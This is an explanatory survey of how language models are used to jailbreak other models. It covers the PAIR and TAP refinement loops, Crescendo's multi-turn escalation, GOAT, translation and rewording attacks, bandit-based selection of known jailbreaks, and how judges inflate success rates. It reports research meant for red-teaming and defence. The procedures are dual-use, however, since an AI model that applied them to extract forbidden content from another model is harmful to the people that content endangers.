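# Safety-trained language models as generators of attacks on other models

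## What does it mean for one model to attack another?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Companies train chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon. Users have tried to get round those refusals since the first such chatbots appeared, at first by writing trick messages by hand. Language models can now do much of that writing, with one model composing the message and another receiving it. Security teams use this method to find weaknesses before anyone exploits them, but it works just as well for people who want the forbidden answers. The model writing the message may have had the same refusal training as the one receiving it.

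### Why safety training leaves gaps

Developers build a chatbot in stages. Pretraining on a large amount of text teaches the model languages, facts and unusual formats such as computer code. Further training makes it follow instructions. Safety training then makes a refusal the model's most likely reply to a harmful request. According to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), safety training typically uses people's preferences between candidate answers and feedback from other AI models.

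Developers cannot simply maximize refusals. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) scores models on both harmful and harmless requests of the same type, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come top. A model therefore has to learn the boundary between the two from examples, and no collection of examples contains every phrasing of a harmful request in every language and format.

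Wei and colleagues traced the resulting failures to two causes. In the first, "competing objectives", a prompt can set the model's training to be helpful and follow instructions against its training to be safe, so that complying becomes more likely than refusing. The second, "mismatched generalization", arises because the pretraining data is larger than the safety training data. Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model, refused to say what tools a person needs to cut down a stop sign, but answered when the same question was encoded as a string of letters and digits. The model had probably learned the encoding in pretraining, while the safety examples probably contained nothing like it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the same weakness as overfitting, in which the model learns the patterns in its limited safety training data too narrowly.

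Wei and colleagues tested the idea on 32 harmful requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to probe their own models. Attacks based on the two causes succeeded on all 32, even though the developers had used such examples to guide their safety training.

Those models date from early 2023, and current ones refuse plain requests far more reliably. But Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) re-tested established attacks and defences on newer models and concluded that such refusals are weak evidence of how a model holds up under attack. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports an extreme case. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Adding one short, reusable piece of text raised the figure to as much as 99.4%.

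### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request its safety training should have led it to refuse. It has two parts that are worth keeping separate: the harmful goal, which is the forbidden request itself, and the wording the attacker wraps around it. (Some definitions are wider. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* entry, from a catalogue of attack techniques, also covers tampering with the model's internals.)

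A single harmful answer may be of little use to an attacker. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk on testing at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies contrasted a one-off toxic reply with a method that reliably yields accurate harmful information over the many exchanges a serious project needs. Such a method is a universal jailbreak, which an attacker can reuse because it works on most harmful requests in a domain. The research nonprofit FAR.AI sets the threshold at three quarters of those requests.

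AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, also from December 2025, recorded universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested. Seven months later, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the weaker two of four leading models, but no universal one against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This result covers only the attacks FAR.AI ran, and FAR.AI deliberately held some back. Davies credited such gains in resistance to jailbreaks mostly to investment in extra training and in separate classifiers that screen conversations, and only slightly to models becoming more capable.

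Prompt injection is a different kind of attack from a jailbreak. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains hidden text telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The user is the victim, and the attacker is whoever sent the email. In a jailbreak, the user is normally the attacker, and the people at risk are outside the conversation, such as the target of the weapon or the fraud. According to the programming site Real Python, a jailbreak works against the model's own restrictions, while an injection exploits the fact that untrusted text and trusted instructions reach the model in one stream.

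The categories overlap, because hidden text in a web page can also carry a jailbreak. Mia and colleagues therefore consider how an attack gets in separately from what it is for. They count an injection as a jailbreak only if it breaks an explicit safety policy, so hidden text that just steers a shopping agent towards the wrong product would not qualify.

### Attacker, target and judge

An automated attack needs three roles. Suppose an online shop has trained its assistant bot to refuse requests for a staff-only discount code. To test how well the refusal holds, an engineer at the shop has a second language model try to get the code from the bot. The second model is the attacker model, and the bot is the target model.

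The engineer gives the attacker its goal in a line: get the staff code. The attacker writes an opening message in which a customer asks whether any codes are going. The bot replies that it cannot share staff offers. A third model, the judge, receives the goal and the bot's reply and records a failure. The attacker then sees the reply and the verdict, and tries again, this time as a new employee who has mislaid a welcome email. The bot hands over a code, the judge records a success, and the engineer has a conversation to use in retraining the bot. (Not every method feeds results back in this way; some attackers write all their messages in advance.)

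The judge compares the reply with the original goal and ignores the attacker's message. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), builds this into its formal definition because the message may look nothing like the goal. The judge can still be wrong. If the bot made up a code that fails at the checkout, a judge that only checks whether the bot refused would count that as a success.

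*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models and scored the results in several ways. One attack translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that searched for refusal phrases rated this attack successful in 96.0% of cases, while a language model that checked whether the reply was specific and convincing rated it successful in 2.7%. Of 50 final replies examined from one target, 31 only translated the request back into English.

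One model can fill more than one of the three roles. In another attack that Nguyen and colleagues ran, the target itself rewrote the prompts used against it.

### Counting successes

Researchers report results as an attack success rate, which can be calculated per attempt or per goal. Suppose the engineer has 10 goals for the bot (the staff code, a supplier's prices and so on) and the attacker makes 10 attempts at each. If 6 of the 100 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 6%. The rate per goal depends on how those successes are distributed, because a goal usually counts as achieved once any attempt at it works. It is 60% if the 6 successes fall on 6 different goals, and 10% if they all fall on the same goal.

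When every attempt at a goal has the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt, which has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, even though the attack itself has not improved. Real attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to work, so the formula gives only a sense of scale. Even so, it shows how a low published rate per attempt can become a substantial chance of success over many attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a firm that tests AI models, gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance of breaking per attempt on chemical-weapons requests. By the formula, 50 attempts at that rate would have about a 50% chance of producing at least one break. According to one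 set of figures from Gray Swan's public competitions, where people do the attacking, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, and 1,179 of the 4,508 participants got at least one break.

Sending an undisguised request many times can work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study by Chu and colleagues of 17 jailbreak methods. Chu's team gave each method around 50 attempts per goal but sent the undisguised requests only once, and those requests succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each undisguised request 50 times, with the model's output made more random, and succeeded on 83% of goals. In Chu's study, the best of the 17 methods had scored 88% and most of the others under 60%. The two teams used different judges, so their figures are not exactly comparable,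 but most of the elaborate methods' apparent advantage may have come from the extra attempts.

Some of Chu's "harmful" requests were also not very harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal as broken only if every attempt succeeds, which measures how reliable an attack is. A more lenient count requires only one success. With five tries, an attack that works half the time meets the lenient standard 97% of the time and the strict one 3% of the time. The lenient count suits an attacker who needs one answer and can recognise it, while the strict count suits one who needs the attack to work on demand.

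The judge's errors then distort whichever rate a researcher picks. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which exactly half of attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge's errors are more often failed attacks counted as successes on the first system, and more often missed successes on the second, the reported rates are 60% and 46%, and the second system looks safer.

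### What the attacker can see

The attacker in the shop saw only the bot's replies. This is called black-box access, and any customer of a commercial chatbot has it. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters (its "weights") and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the chance of a given answer. The attacker can use these to search mathematically for inputs that work, which often look like gibberish. Anyone can get white-box access to an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, and can also retrain it to stop refusing requests. A black-box attacker can practise on an open-weight model and hope that the same attacks work on the target.

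Most attacks written by a language model need only black-box access, because the attacker model works with ordinary sentences and replies. Xu and colleagues treat these attacks as one of seven classes, and as one of the three that have dominated research since 2023. They attribute this to automation, since the attacker model produces and refines varied prompts with little human effort.

### From hand-written tests to model-written ones

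People attacked chatbots by hand long before they used language models to do it. In 2016 Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Researchers responded by paying people to write awkward questions to test chatbots. This was slow and expensive, and it covered only what the writers thought of.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write the attacks. ("Red teaming" is a security term for attacking a system to find its flaws.) Their target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a large DeepMind model, and Gopher also wrote the questions. A smaller model, trained to recognise offensive language, judged the replies. Prompted only for a list of questions to ask someone, Gopher produced half a million, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive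 reply.

The team then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. The rate of offensive replies rose above 40%, but the questions became less varied: 78% contained the word "invisible", and most of these were versions of what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. With a setting that kept the attacker closer to its original behaviour, its questions were about as varied and as difficult for the chatbot as those written by paid human adversaries.

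Neither model in that experiment had been through refusal training, so there were no refusals to bypass and, strictly speaking, no jailbreaks. Jailbreaks appeared with ChatGPT, whose users shared hand-written ones on social media. The best known, "DAN", used dense instructions to make the model play a character of that name. Developers have since made serious use of attacks written by models. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July 2026 OpenAI had an in-house attacker, GPT-Red, which it used to harden GPT-5.6 against prompt injection.

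A safety-trained model can write harmful requests that it would itself refuse to answer. The methods section of *Jailbroken* contains an early example. Wei and colleagues wanted more harmful requests than their first 32, so they had GPT-4 write them, and kept 317 that neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 would answer. GPT-4 could consistently write these requests and refuse to answer them, because asking for something dangerous doesn't give anyone the means to do it. An attacker model is in much the same position. Its message to the target need not contain any forbidden information, and may read like role play or an office email. The target supplies the harmful part. A model that would never answer a harmful question itself may therefore still help someone get the answer from another model.

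## How does a model find and refine a jailbreak?

The attacker in the shop example got its discount code on the second try, after reading the bot's first refusal. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) turned this kind of exchange into a general procedure called Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). Later researchers have mostly extended PAIR or compared their own methods against it.

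### The basic loop

In PAIR, an attacker model receives a one-line harmful goal and instructions that explain its job, suggest a style of persuasion and give a few examples. It writes a prompt, and the target model answers with no memory of earlier attempts. A judge then scores the answer as a success or a failure. After a failure, PAIR adds the prompt, answer and score to the attacker's history, and the attacker writes another prompt.

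From the score, the attacker learns only that it failed, but the answer can contain hints about what to try next, as the shop bot's first refusal did. Before each new prompt, PAIR's attacker also has to write a short assessment of what to change. Chao and colleagues removed parts of the instructions to see which mattered. Against Vicuna, an open model with little safety training, PAIR succeeded on 93% of goals with the full instructions, 87% without the written assessment, and 76% without the examples.

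The team ran 30 copies of the loop in parallel and stopped each after three tries, so each goal used at most 90 queries. They chose short runs because most successes came on the first or second try. Longer runs added little, and beyond about 50 tries performance fell because the attacker got stuck repeating itself. PAIR's success therefore seems to come more from many fresh starts than from refining each prompt. That fits what Chouldechova and colleagues found when they sent the same undisguised requests repeatedly.

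With the open model Mixtral as attacker, PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 goals against Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro and 48% against GPT-4. Its successful attacks took between 10 and 24 queries on average, while GCG, the leading white-box method of the time, used about 256,000 per goal. But PAIR succeeded on only 4% of goals against Llama 2, and on 3% and 0% against two early Claude models.

### Where the loop breaks

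The attacker model may refuse to take part. When Chao and colleagues replaced Mixtral with GPT-3.5, a larger, safety-trained model, the success rate against Vicuna dropped from 88% to 69%. They suspected that the safety training hindered the attack, although GPT-3.5 also had more trouble with the required output format.

When the attacking model refuses to write an attack, the target can appear to have resisted one. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a small study with five conversations per target, the attacker refused to write anything on three of the turns meant for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini was jailbroken in one conversation, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6, but it also faced fewer attacks.

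An attacker can also drift from its goal. Suppose the shop's attacker softens its request until it only asks whether staff discounts exist. The bot answers, but the answer doesn't advance the attack. The judge should detect this, but only after the attacker has used a query.

### Searching along several branches

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, dealt with drift by checking prompts before sending them. Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), works in rounds:

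1. The attacker writes four variations of each prompt still in play.
2. An evaluator model deletes the variations that no longer ask for the original goal.
3. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores the answers. One full success ends the search.
4. Otherwise the ten highest-scoring prompts go through to the next round, up to a limit of ten rounds.

PAIR is a special case of TAP, with one variation per round and no deletions. Mehrotra and colleagues ran both methods on the same 50 goals, with Vicuna as attacker and GPT-4 as judge. The query counts are averages.

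| Target | PAIR: goals achieved | PAIR: queries | TAP: goals achieved | TAP: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |

The team then removed each addition in turn, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without branching, success fell from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated the unbranched search 40 times to make up for its smaller number of queries, so extra attempts alone don't explain the benefit of choosing among variations. Without the check for drift, success fell to 72% and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. The method keeps only ten prompts each round, and Mehrotra and colleagues point out that off-topic prompts can fill all ten places.

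### Attacks spread over a conversation

PAIR and TAP look for one message that works by itself. Real chatbots also use earlier messages as context, which an attacker can exploit. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, which opens with a harmless question about the topic and moves toward the goal in small steps. Each step refers back to something the target has just written, so no single message has to look harmful.

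The target's own earlier replies can make it much more likely to comply. Researchers tested this on Llama 2 70B with a mild goal, getting it to write a paragraph containing a swear word, and measured how likely its reply was to begin by agreeing. After two innocent questions about the history of swearing, the final request had a 99.9% chance of getting such a reply. Leaving out the first question cut the chance to 17.3%. When the final message named the swear word instead of referring back to the target's text, the chance fell below 1%.

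In the automated version, GPT-4 plays the attacker for up to ten rounds. When the target refuses, the software deletes the refused question from the target's history, and the attacker, which keeps a record of what failed, rephrases it. Against GPT-4, an average of 56% of runs succeeded, and the attack achieved 98% of the 50 goals at least once in ten runs. PAIR, with the same attacker and judge, reached 40% and 76% on the same measures. Russinovich and colleagues warn that the attacker's safety training can make it resist writing these conversations.

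*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) gave the attacker more freedom. The attacker model, which Meta had trained to be helpful without regard to safety, received descriptions of seven known techniques and could choose or combine them during the conversation. On each turn it wrote an observation about the last reply, a thought about its progress, a strategy, and then the message, which was the only part the target saw. Because the attacker judged its own progress, the method needed no separate judge until the conversation was over.

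GOAT succeeded at least once on 97% of goals against Llama 3.1 8B and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo when limited to ten conversations per goal and five turns per conversation. It beat Crescendo under the same limits, though five turns gives Crescendo little room to escalate gradually, as it is designed to do. Pavlova and colleagues also describe a failure specific to GOAT's design, in which a weaker attacker model sometimes responds to the strategy it has just written instead of carrying it out.

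### How later models fare

All those rates are for models from 2023 and 2024. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), TAP succeeded 78% of the time against GPT-3.5, 36% against GPT-4o and 17% against Claude Sonnet 4. The original TAP paper reported a much higher rate for GPT-4o (94%) but a much lower one for Llama 2 (4%, compared with 34% in *CASCADE*). A different choice of goals, attacker, judge or model version can evidently raise or lower a result substantially, so comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies.

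*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) is the largest recent test and covers three Anthropic models. Franco ran a smaller version of TAP on 7,826 goals. The attackers were open models with their refusals removed. The attack succeeded on 8.5% of goals against Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against the newer Fable 5.1. Where Franco ran PAIR, it did slightly worse than TAP. Fixed disguises such as ciphers and stock role play worked in at most 0.2% of attempts.

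Fable 5's lower figure includes many prompts that it never answered. Among those it did answer, TAP's success rate was 9.7%, close to the 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 faced a newer attacker model than the other two, so its higher rate may partly reflect a stronger attacker. The goals range from child abuse to copyright and medical advice, so the averages are a poor guide to TAP's success on the requests that developers guard against most heavily.

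Most successes came within the first one or two refinements, as with PAIR in 2023. Franco also tried a simpler attack, in which the attacker rewrites the request once in persuasive terms, without feedback. It succeeded on 3.0% of goals against Opus 4.8 and 0.4% against Fable 5. Against Fable 5.1 it succeeded on 7.6%, nearly as often as the full tree search, so how much refinement adds depends on the target.

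This is consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, because a tree search looks for a prompt that achieves one goal, and that prompt may not work for another.

### Judging the answers

Every rate above depends on a judge, and a refinement loop magnifies the judge's mistakes. Chao and colleagues compared six automated judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 prompts and answers. GPT-4 matched the experts' verdict most often, in 88% of cases, but it counted 16% of the failed attacks as successes. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, counted only 7% of them as successes but missed 47% of the real ones. The team chose Llama Guard because they preferred to undercount successes.

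Even a 7% false positive rate matters when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose 20 attempts all fail, and the judge wrongly passes each one with a 7% chance, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false success is then 1 − 0.93^20, or about 77%. With GPT-4's 16% rate, it is about 97%. The chance should be lower in real loops, because many failures are plain refusals that no reasonable judge would pass. But the loop stops at the first success the judge reports, so it tends to select the answers the judge gets wrong.

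In Franco's study, a fast judge steered each search, and a panel of five models from different companies then re-examined everything it had passed. A success counted only if four of the five agreed. The panel upheld 54% of TAP's reported successes against Opus 4.8 and only 15.5% of PAIR's. The panel members also disagreed, with GPT-6 Astra Pro rating 66.5% of the re-examined answers harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash rating 20% harmful.

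Safety training can interfere with judges too. Russinovich and colleagues found that GPT-4, used as a judge, sometimes concluded that an answer had completed the forbidden task but refused to record a success because the answer broke safety rules. They added a second judge to read the first one's reasoning and overturn such verdicts.

The most influential attempt to fix judging began with a result that didn't hold up. Other researchers had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic broke GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce this, most of the answers were vacuous or incoherent. They built a benchmark, StrongREJECT, with 313 forbidden prompts that ask for specific, checkable information. Its judge first decides whether the answer is a refusal and then rates how specific and how convincing it is:

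score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two ratings run from 0 to 1. The overall score is 0 both for a refusal and for an answer that agrees to help but offers nothing of substance.

To check the StrongREJECT judge, five people rated 1,361 answers to prompts from 17 jailbreak methods. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated success by an average of 0.48 compared with the human ratings, PAIR's original scoring prompt overstated it by 0.15, and the StrongREJECT judge was off by 0.01. Souly and colleagues concluded that many earlier papers had exaggerated how well their attacks worked.

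They then scored 37 jailbreak methods on all 313 prompts against GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. Most scored below 0.2 against GPT-4o. The most effective were PAIR and the one-shot persuasion method that Franco later used, both of which use a model to write the attack. But an attacker who tried all 37 methods and kept the best answer to each prompt would have averaged at least 0.95 on every target.

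Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later tested the judges themselves in *JailMeter*. They collected 330 answers from GPT-4o mini to jailbreak prompts, excluding explicit refusals. Human labelers counted only 73 as real successes, so a judge that looked only for refusals would have been wrong about more than three quarters of the 330. The paper's judge first extracts the parts of an answer that bear on the original question, because jailbreaks tend to surround those parts with irrelevant text that misleads a model reading the whole answer.

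*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on that set and on another of 400 answers. The best, JADES, splits the harmful question into weighted sub-questions and scores each separately. It agreed with the human labels 92% and 95% of the time, and StrongREJECT did nearly as well. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did worse, and about 35% of the successes it reported on the 330 hard cases were false. Pavlova and colleagues had used that judge for GOAT, running it on a different model, so GOAT's 97% and 88% may well be too high.

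The comparison between two targets in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) also depended on the standard of success. By a technical standard, attacks succeeded 60.9% of the time on GPT-4o and 40% on Claude Sonnet 4. When the researchers counted only answers that would help someone do harm, the rates fell to 45.8% and 0%. The Claude answers that the technical standard counted as successful attacks included harmless reinterpretations of the request and answers that identified the jailbreak.

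### Is a jailbroken answer any use?

Even a detailed and convincing answer may be wrong, and few judges know enough about weapons or poisons to tell. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round this by making models refuse questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse maths or biology questions, applied eight jailbreaks and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys, counting only the questions the model agreed to answer:

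tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

Jailbreaking a model with PAIR or TAP can make its answers much less accurate. Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 94% of a set of grade-school maths problems, but PAIR reduced that accuracy by as much as 91%, to about 8%. Accuracy barely fell when the refusals were undone by further training or by filling the prompt with examples of compliance, so the model still had the knowledge. The loss probably comes from the rewriting, because an attacker that wraps a question in a story can lose or change a detail the answer depends on. Nikolić and colleagues told TAP's attacker to leave the core of the question unchanged, but accuracy still fell sharply.

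Another experiment tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training by rewording maths problems to be about subjects such as bombs. PAIR and TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26% compared with the same problems reworded to be about things like unicorns. Larger Llama models, up to 405 billion parameters, did not consistently lose less accuracy than smaller ones when jailbroken.

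By contrast, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that larger models lost less of their ability when jailbroken. They applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models and gave them five biology tests. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Performance fell more on questions that needed more reasoning than on questions of recall. One automated attack got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers with almost no loss of ability. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

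The two studies tested different kinds of attack, so they conflict less than they seem to. None of Zhu's 28 jailbreaks needed a language model to write it, and 19 of them hid the request in a cipher. Stronger models are better at decoding ciphers, which accounts for much of the improvement. Decoding skill doesn't help when an attacker model has garbled the question, because the missing detail is no longer in the prompt. A more capable attacker might garble fewer questions, but neither study tested that. For each jailbreak, Zhu's team also reported the best result from ten ways of asking, which is a fair way to represent a determined attacker but lowers the measured tax.

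Longer tasks may be another exception. Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test on a multi-step biology task, using a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. A selection of the jailbreaks cut the model's performance by an average of 40%.

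## How are known attacks translated, combined and turned into new ones?

PAIR, TAP and similar methods write new prompts for every goal. An attacker can also start from the thousands of jailbreak tactics that other people have published. The simplest software translates or rewords a request. More elaborate software chooses and combines published techniques based on what has worked so far. In the most autonomous systems, a coding agent (a language model that can write programs, run them and act on the results) writes new attack methods.

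### Translation and rewording

Wei and colleagues' "mismatched generalization" applies to human languages as well as to encodings. Pretraining text from the web includes some Zulu, but developers tend to concentrate their refusal examples on English and a few other widely used languages. Translation helps an attacker only if the model knows the language well enough to give a useful answer but has seen too few refusals in it to decline.

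In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong and colleagues translated 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used list, and gave them to GPT-4. Fewer than 1% of the English originals got a harmful answer, but nearly half did when translated into Zulu or Scots Gaelic, which are "low-resource" languages, meaning ones with little text available for training. An attacker who could try several such languages on each request succeeded about 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for languages with more text. Hmong and Guarani worked less well because GPT-4, perhaps too weak in those languages, more often gave unclear answers.

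Deng and colleagues also found in 2023 that chatbots were more vulnerable in lower-resource languages. But the early figures were probably too high. Souly and colleagues could not reproduce the Scots Gaelic result from Yong's study, and Nguyen and colleagues' translation attack almost always failed when a strict judge scored it.

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, looked for the same pattern in newer models working as agents, with tools for carrying out tasks. In their automated attacker, STING, one model invents an innocent-looking persona and divides a harmful task into steps. A second model plays the persona in conversation with the target. One judge checks each reply for a refusal, another checks whether the current step is complete, and the attacker uses their feedback to rephrase or move on. STING tries up to ten plans, with up to ten turns for each.

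The team used 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways. The scores below are for English and measure how fully the target carried out the task, for instance by using the right tools in the right order.

| Target | One direct request | STING, up to ten plans |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3% | 34.1% |
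| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0% | 32.3% |

Some of the increase must come from extra attempts, because STING's score for each task is the best of up to ten plans.

Talokar and colleagues then repeated the attacks on three of the targets in Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. For each language they estimated a hazard ratio, which is the chance that the next plan succeeds when all earlier ones have failed, divided by the same chance in English. A ratio above 1 means the target is easier to break in that language. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to break in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, while GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences. Qwen3-Next was harder to break in Hindi and Telugu, mainly because it mishandled its tools in those languages.

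These results seem to differ from the 2023 pattern. Thin safety training could explain the result for Urdu but is unlikely to explain the one for French. Lower competence outside English doesn't explain the results either, since the models scored between about 70% and 79% on harmless tasks in every language. The study used newer models and tested agents instead of chatbots, so it can't show which change made language matter less. However, two off-the-shelf message filters still generally gave less protection outside English.

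Rewording a request within one language can also help an attack succeed. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, used language models to turn simple harmful requests into technical ones, on the theory that jargon hides a question's purpose while calling for a detailed answer. They sent both kinds of request to 15 open-weight models without any jailbreak. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 50% of the technical requests and 39% of the simple ones. However, the two sets were not matched pairs, and technical questions more often have legitimate uses, so the wording may account for only part of the gap.

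### Why many combinations cancel out

In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether techniques that each work occasionally work more often in pairs. They took 12 simple transformations, such as translation, paraphrase, encryption and putting the request inside a story, and had a language model apply them two at a time. Order matters, so there were 12 × 11 = 132 pairs. The team applied every pair to the 520 AdvBench requests and sent the results to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model.

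Most of the transformations were weak on their own, averaging between 7.0% and 14.8% success depending on the target model. Paraphrase never exceeded 3% success. The exception was the fictional story, which worked on 46.6% of requests against GPT-4 Turbo and on more against the other two models.

A pair of transformations counted as a real combination only if traces of both survived in the final prompt and the pair succeeded more often than either transformation alone. Only 5% to 14% of pairs met both conditions, depending on the target. Even these figures may be too high, because any improvement counted, however small, and some of the 132 pairs would outperform their parts by chance.

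The failures had several causes:

- The first transformation can ruin the input for the second. Scrambling a request's characters left the next step with text it couldn't work on, and most pairs that began this way never produced a prompt with both features.
- The second transformation can erase the first. Paraphrasing an encrypted message, for example, tends to remove the encryption.
- Both can survive without helping. When the team combined prompt injection with any of four disguises, both features remained in about 338 of the 520 prompts on average, but the success rate was 0.76%.
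- A weak technique can dilute a strong one. Adding a story to a weak transformation usually improved on the weak one, but the pair did worse than the story alone.

No pair improved on its parts against all three targets, so an attacker can't expect one good combination to work everywhere. The targets were older models, however, and the software applied each pair regardless of the results. An attacker who learns from the results can drop the combinations that fail.

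### Learning which technique to try next

Testing organisations such as FAR.AI keep a stock of known techniques. Trying each of 70 jailbreaks on each of 9,036 practice requests would take more than 630,000 queries. Shukla and colleagues instead treated the choice of jailbreak as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler has to use some plays to find out which machines pay and the rest on the ones that seem best.

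Thompson sampling, one of the rules they tested, handles this by keeping a tally of successes and failures for each jailbreak. Before each attempt, it randomly draws a plausible success rate for every jailbreak, based on its tally, and uses the jailbreak with the highest draw. If a jailbreak has worked 3 times in 10, the draw could be anything from about 10% to 60%, so it still gets tried. After 300 successes in 1,000 attempts, the draw will nearly always be between 27% and 33%, and the jailbreak will be passed over if another is clearly better. Attempts shift toward the jailbreaks that work without the attacker having to decide when to stop exploring.

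Each rule learned by trying one jailbreak on each practice request, and the team then tested it on 1,239 new requests. The targets were the same 15 open-weight models, with up to 120 billion parameters. Thompson sampling averaged 84.6% success with one attempt per request, even when none of the practice requests came from the same field as the test requests. With five attempts, the best rules reached 97%.

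Learning helped most where the best technique was unusual. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a jailbreak that was among the best for other models succeeded 6% of the time, while Thompson sampling succeeded 49% of the time. An attacker could also practise on one model and attack another. With a related bandit rule, attacks guided by preferences learned on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model succeeded on 87% of requests to the 27-billion-parameter version, two points below learning on the larger model directly.

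The 15 models behind the 97% figure were not well defended, since they already gave harmful answers to 44% of the test requests without a jailbreak. In a small trial on Grok, a commercial model from xAI, attacks using preferences learned on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 21% of the time.

Keeping a tally for each option works for 70 jailbreaks but not for a very large number. WildJailbreak, a public collection, contains about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics. One request and two tactics can be combined in more than 8 trillion ways, and an attacker will try almost none of them. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a system, built by researchers at the bank Capital One, that predicts how well an untried combination will work from its similarity in meaning to earlier ones. An attacker model then writes a prompt from the chosen ingredients, and the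 system uses the judge's verdict to update its predictions.

According to Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*, the predictor has about 2,200 parameters. Over 10,000 trials against three open-weight models, its success rate was more than double that of choosing combinations at random. It also found a jailbreak for nearly every goal in HarmBench, another standard list, but only after 10,000 practice trials and with up to 150 attempts per goal. Each 10,000-trial run took 70 to 120 hours of GPU processing.

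Using similarity doesn't always help. In Shukla's study, the rules that considered each request's content did worse than Thompson sampling, which ignored it. Shukla and colleagues couldn't fully explain this. With only 70 options and thousands of practice requests, a simple tally of each option's results may already provide most of the useful information.

### AutoRISE: an agent that rewrites the attack program

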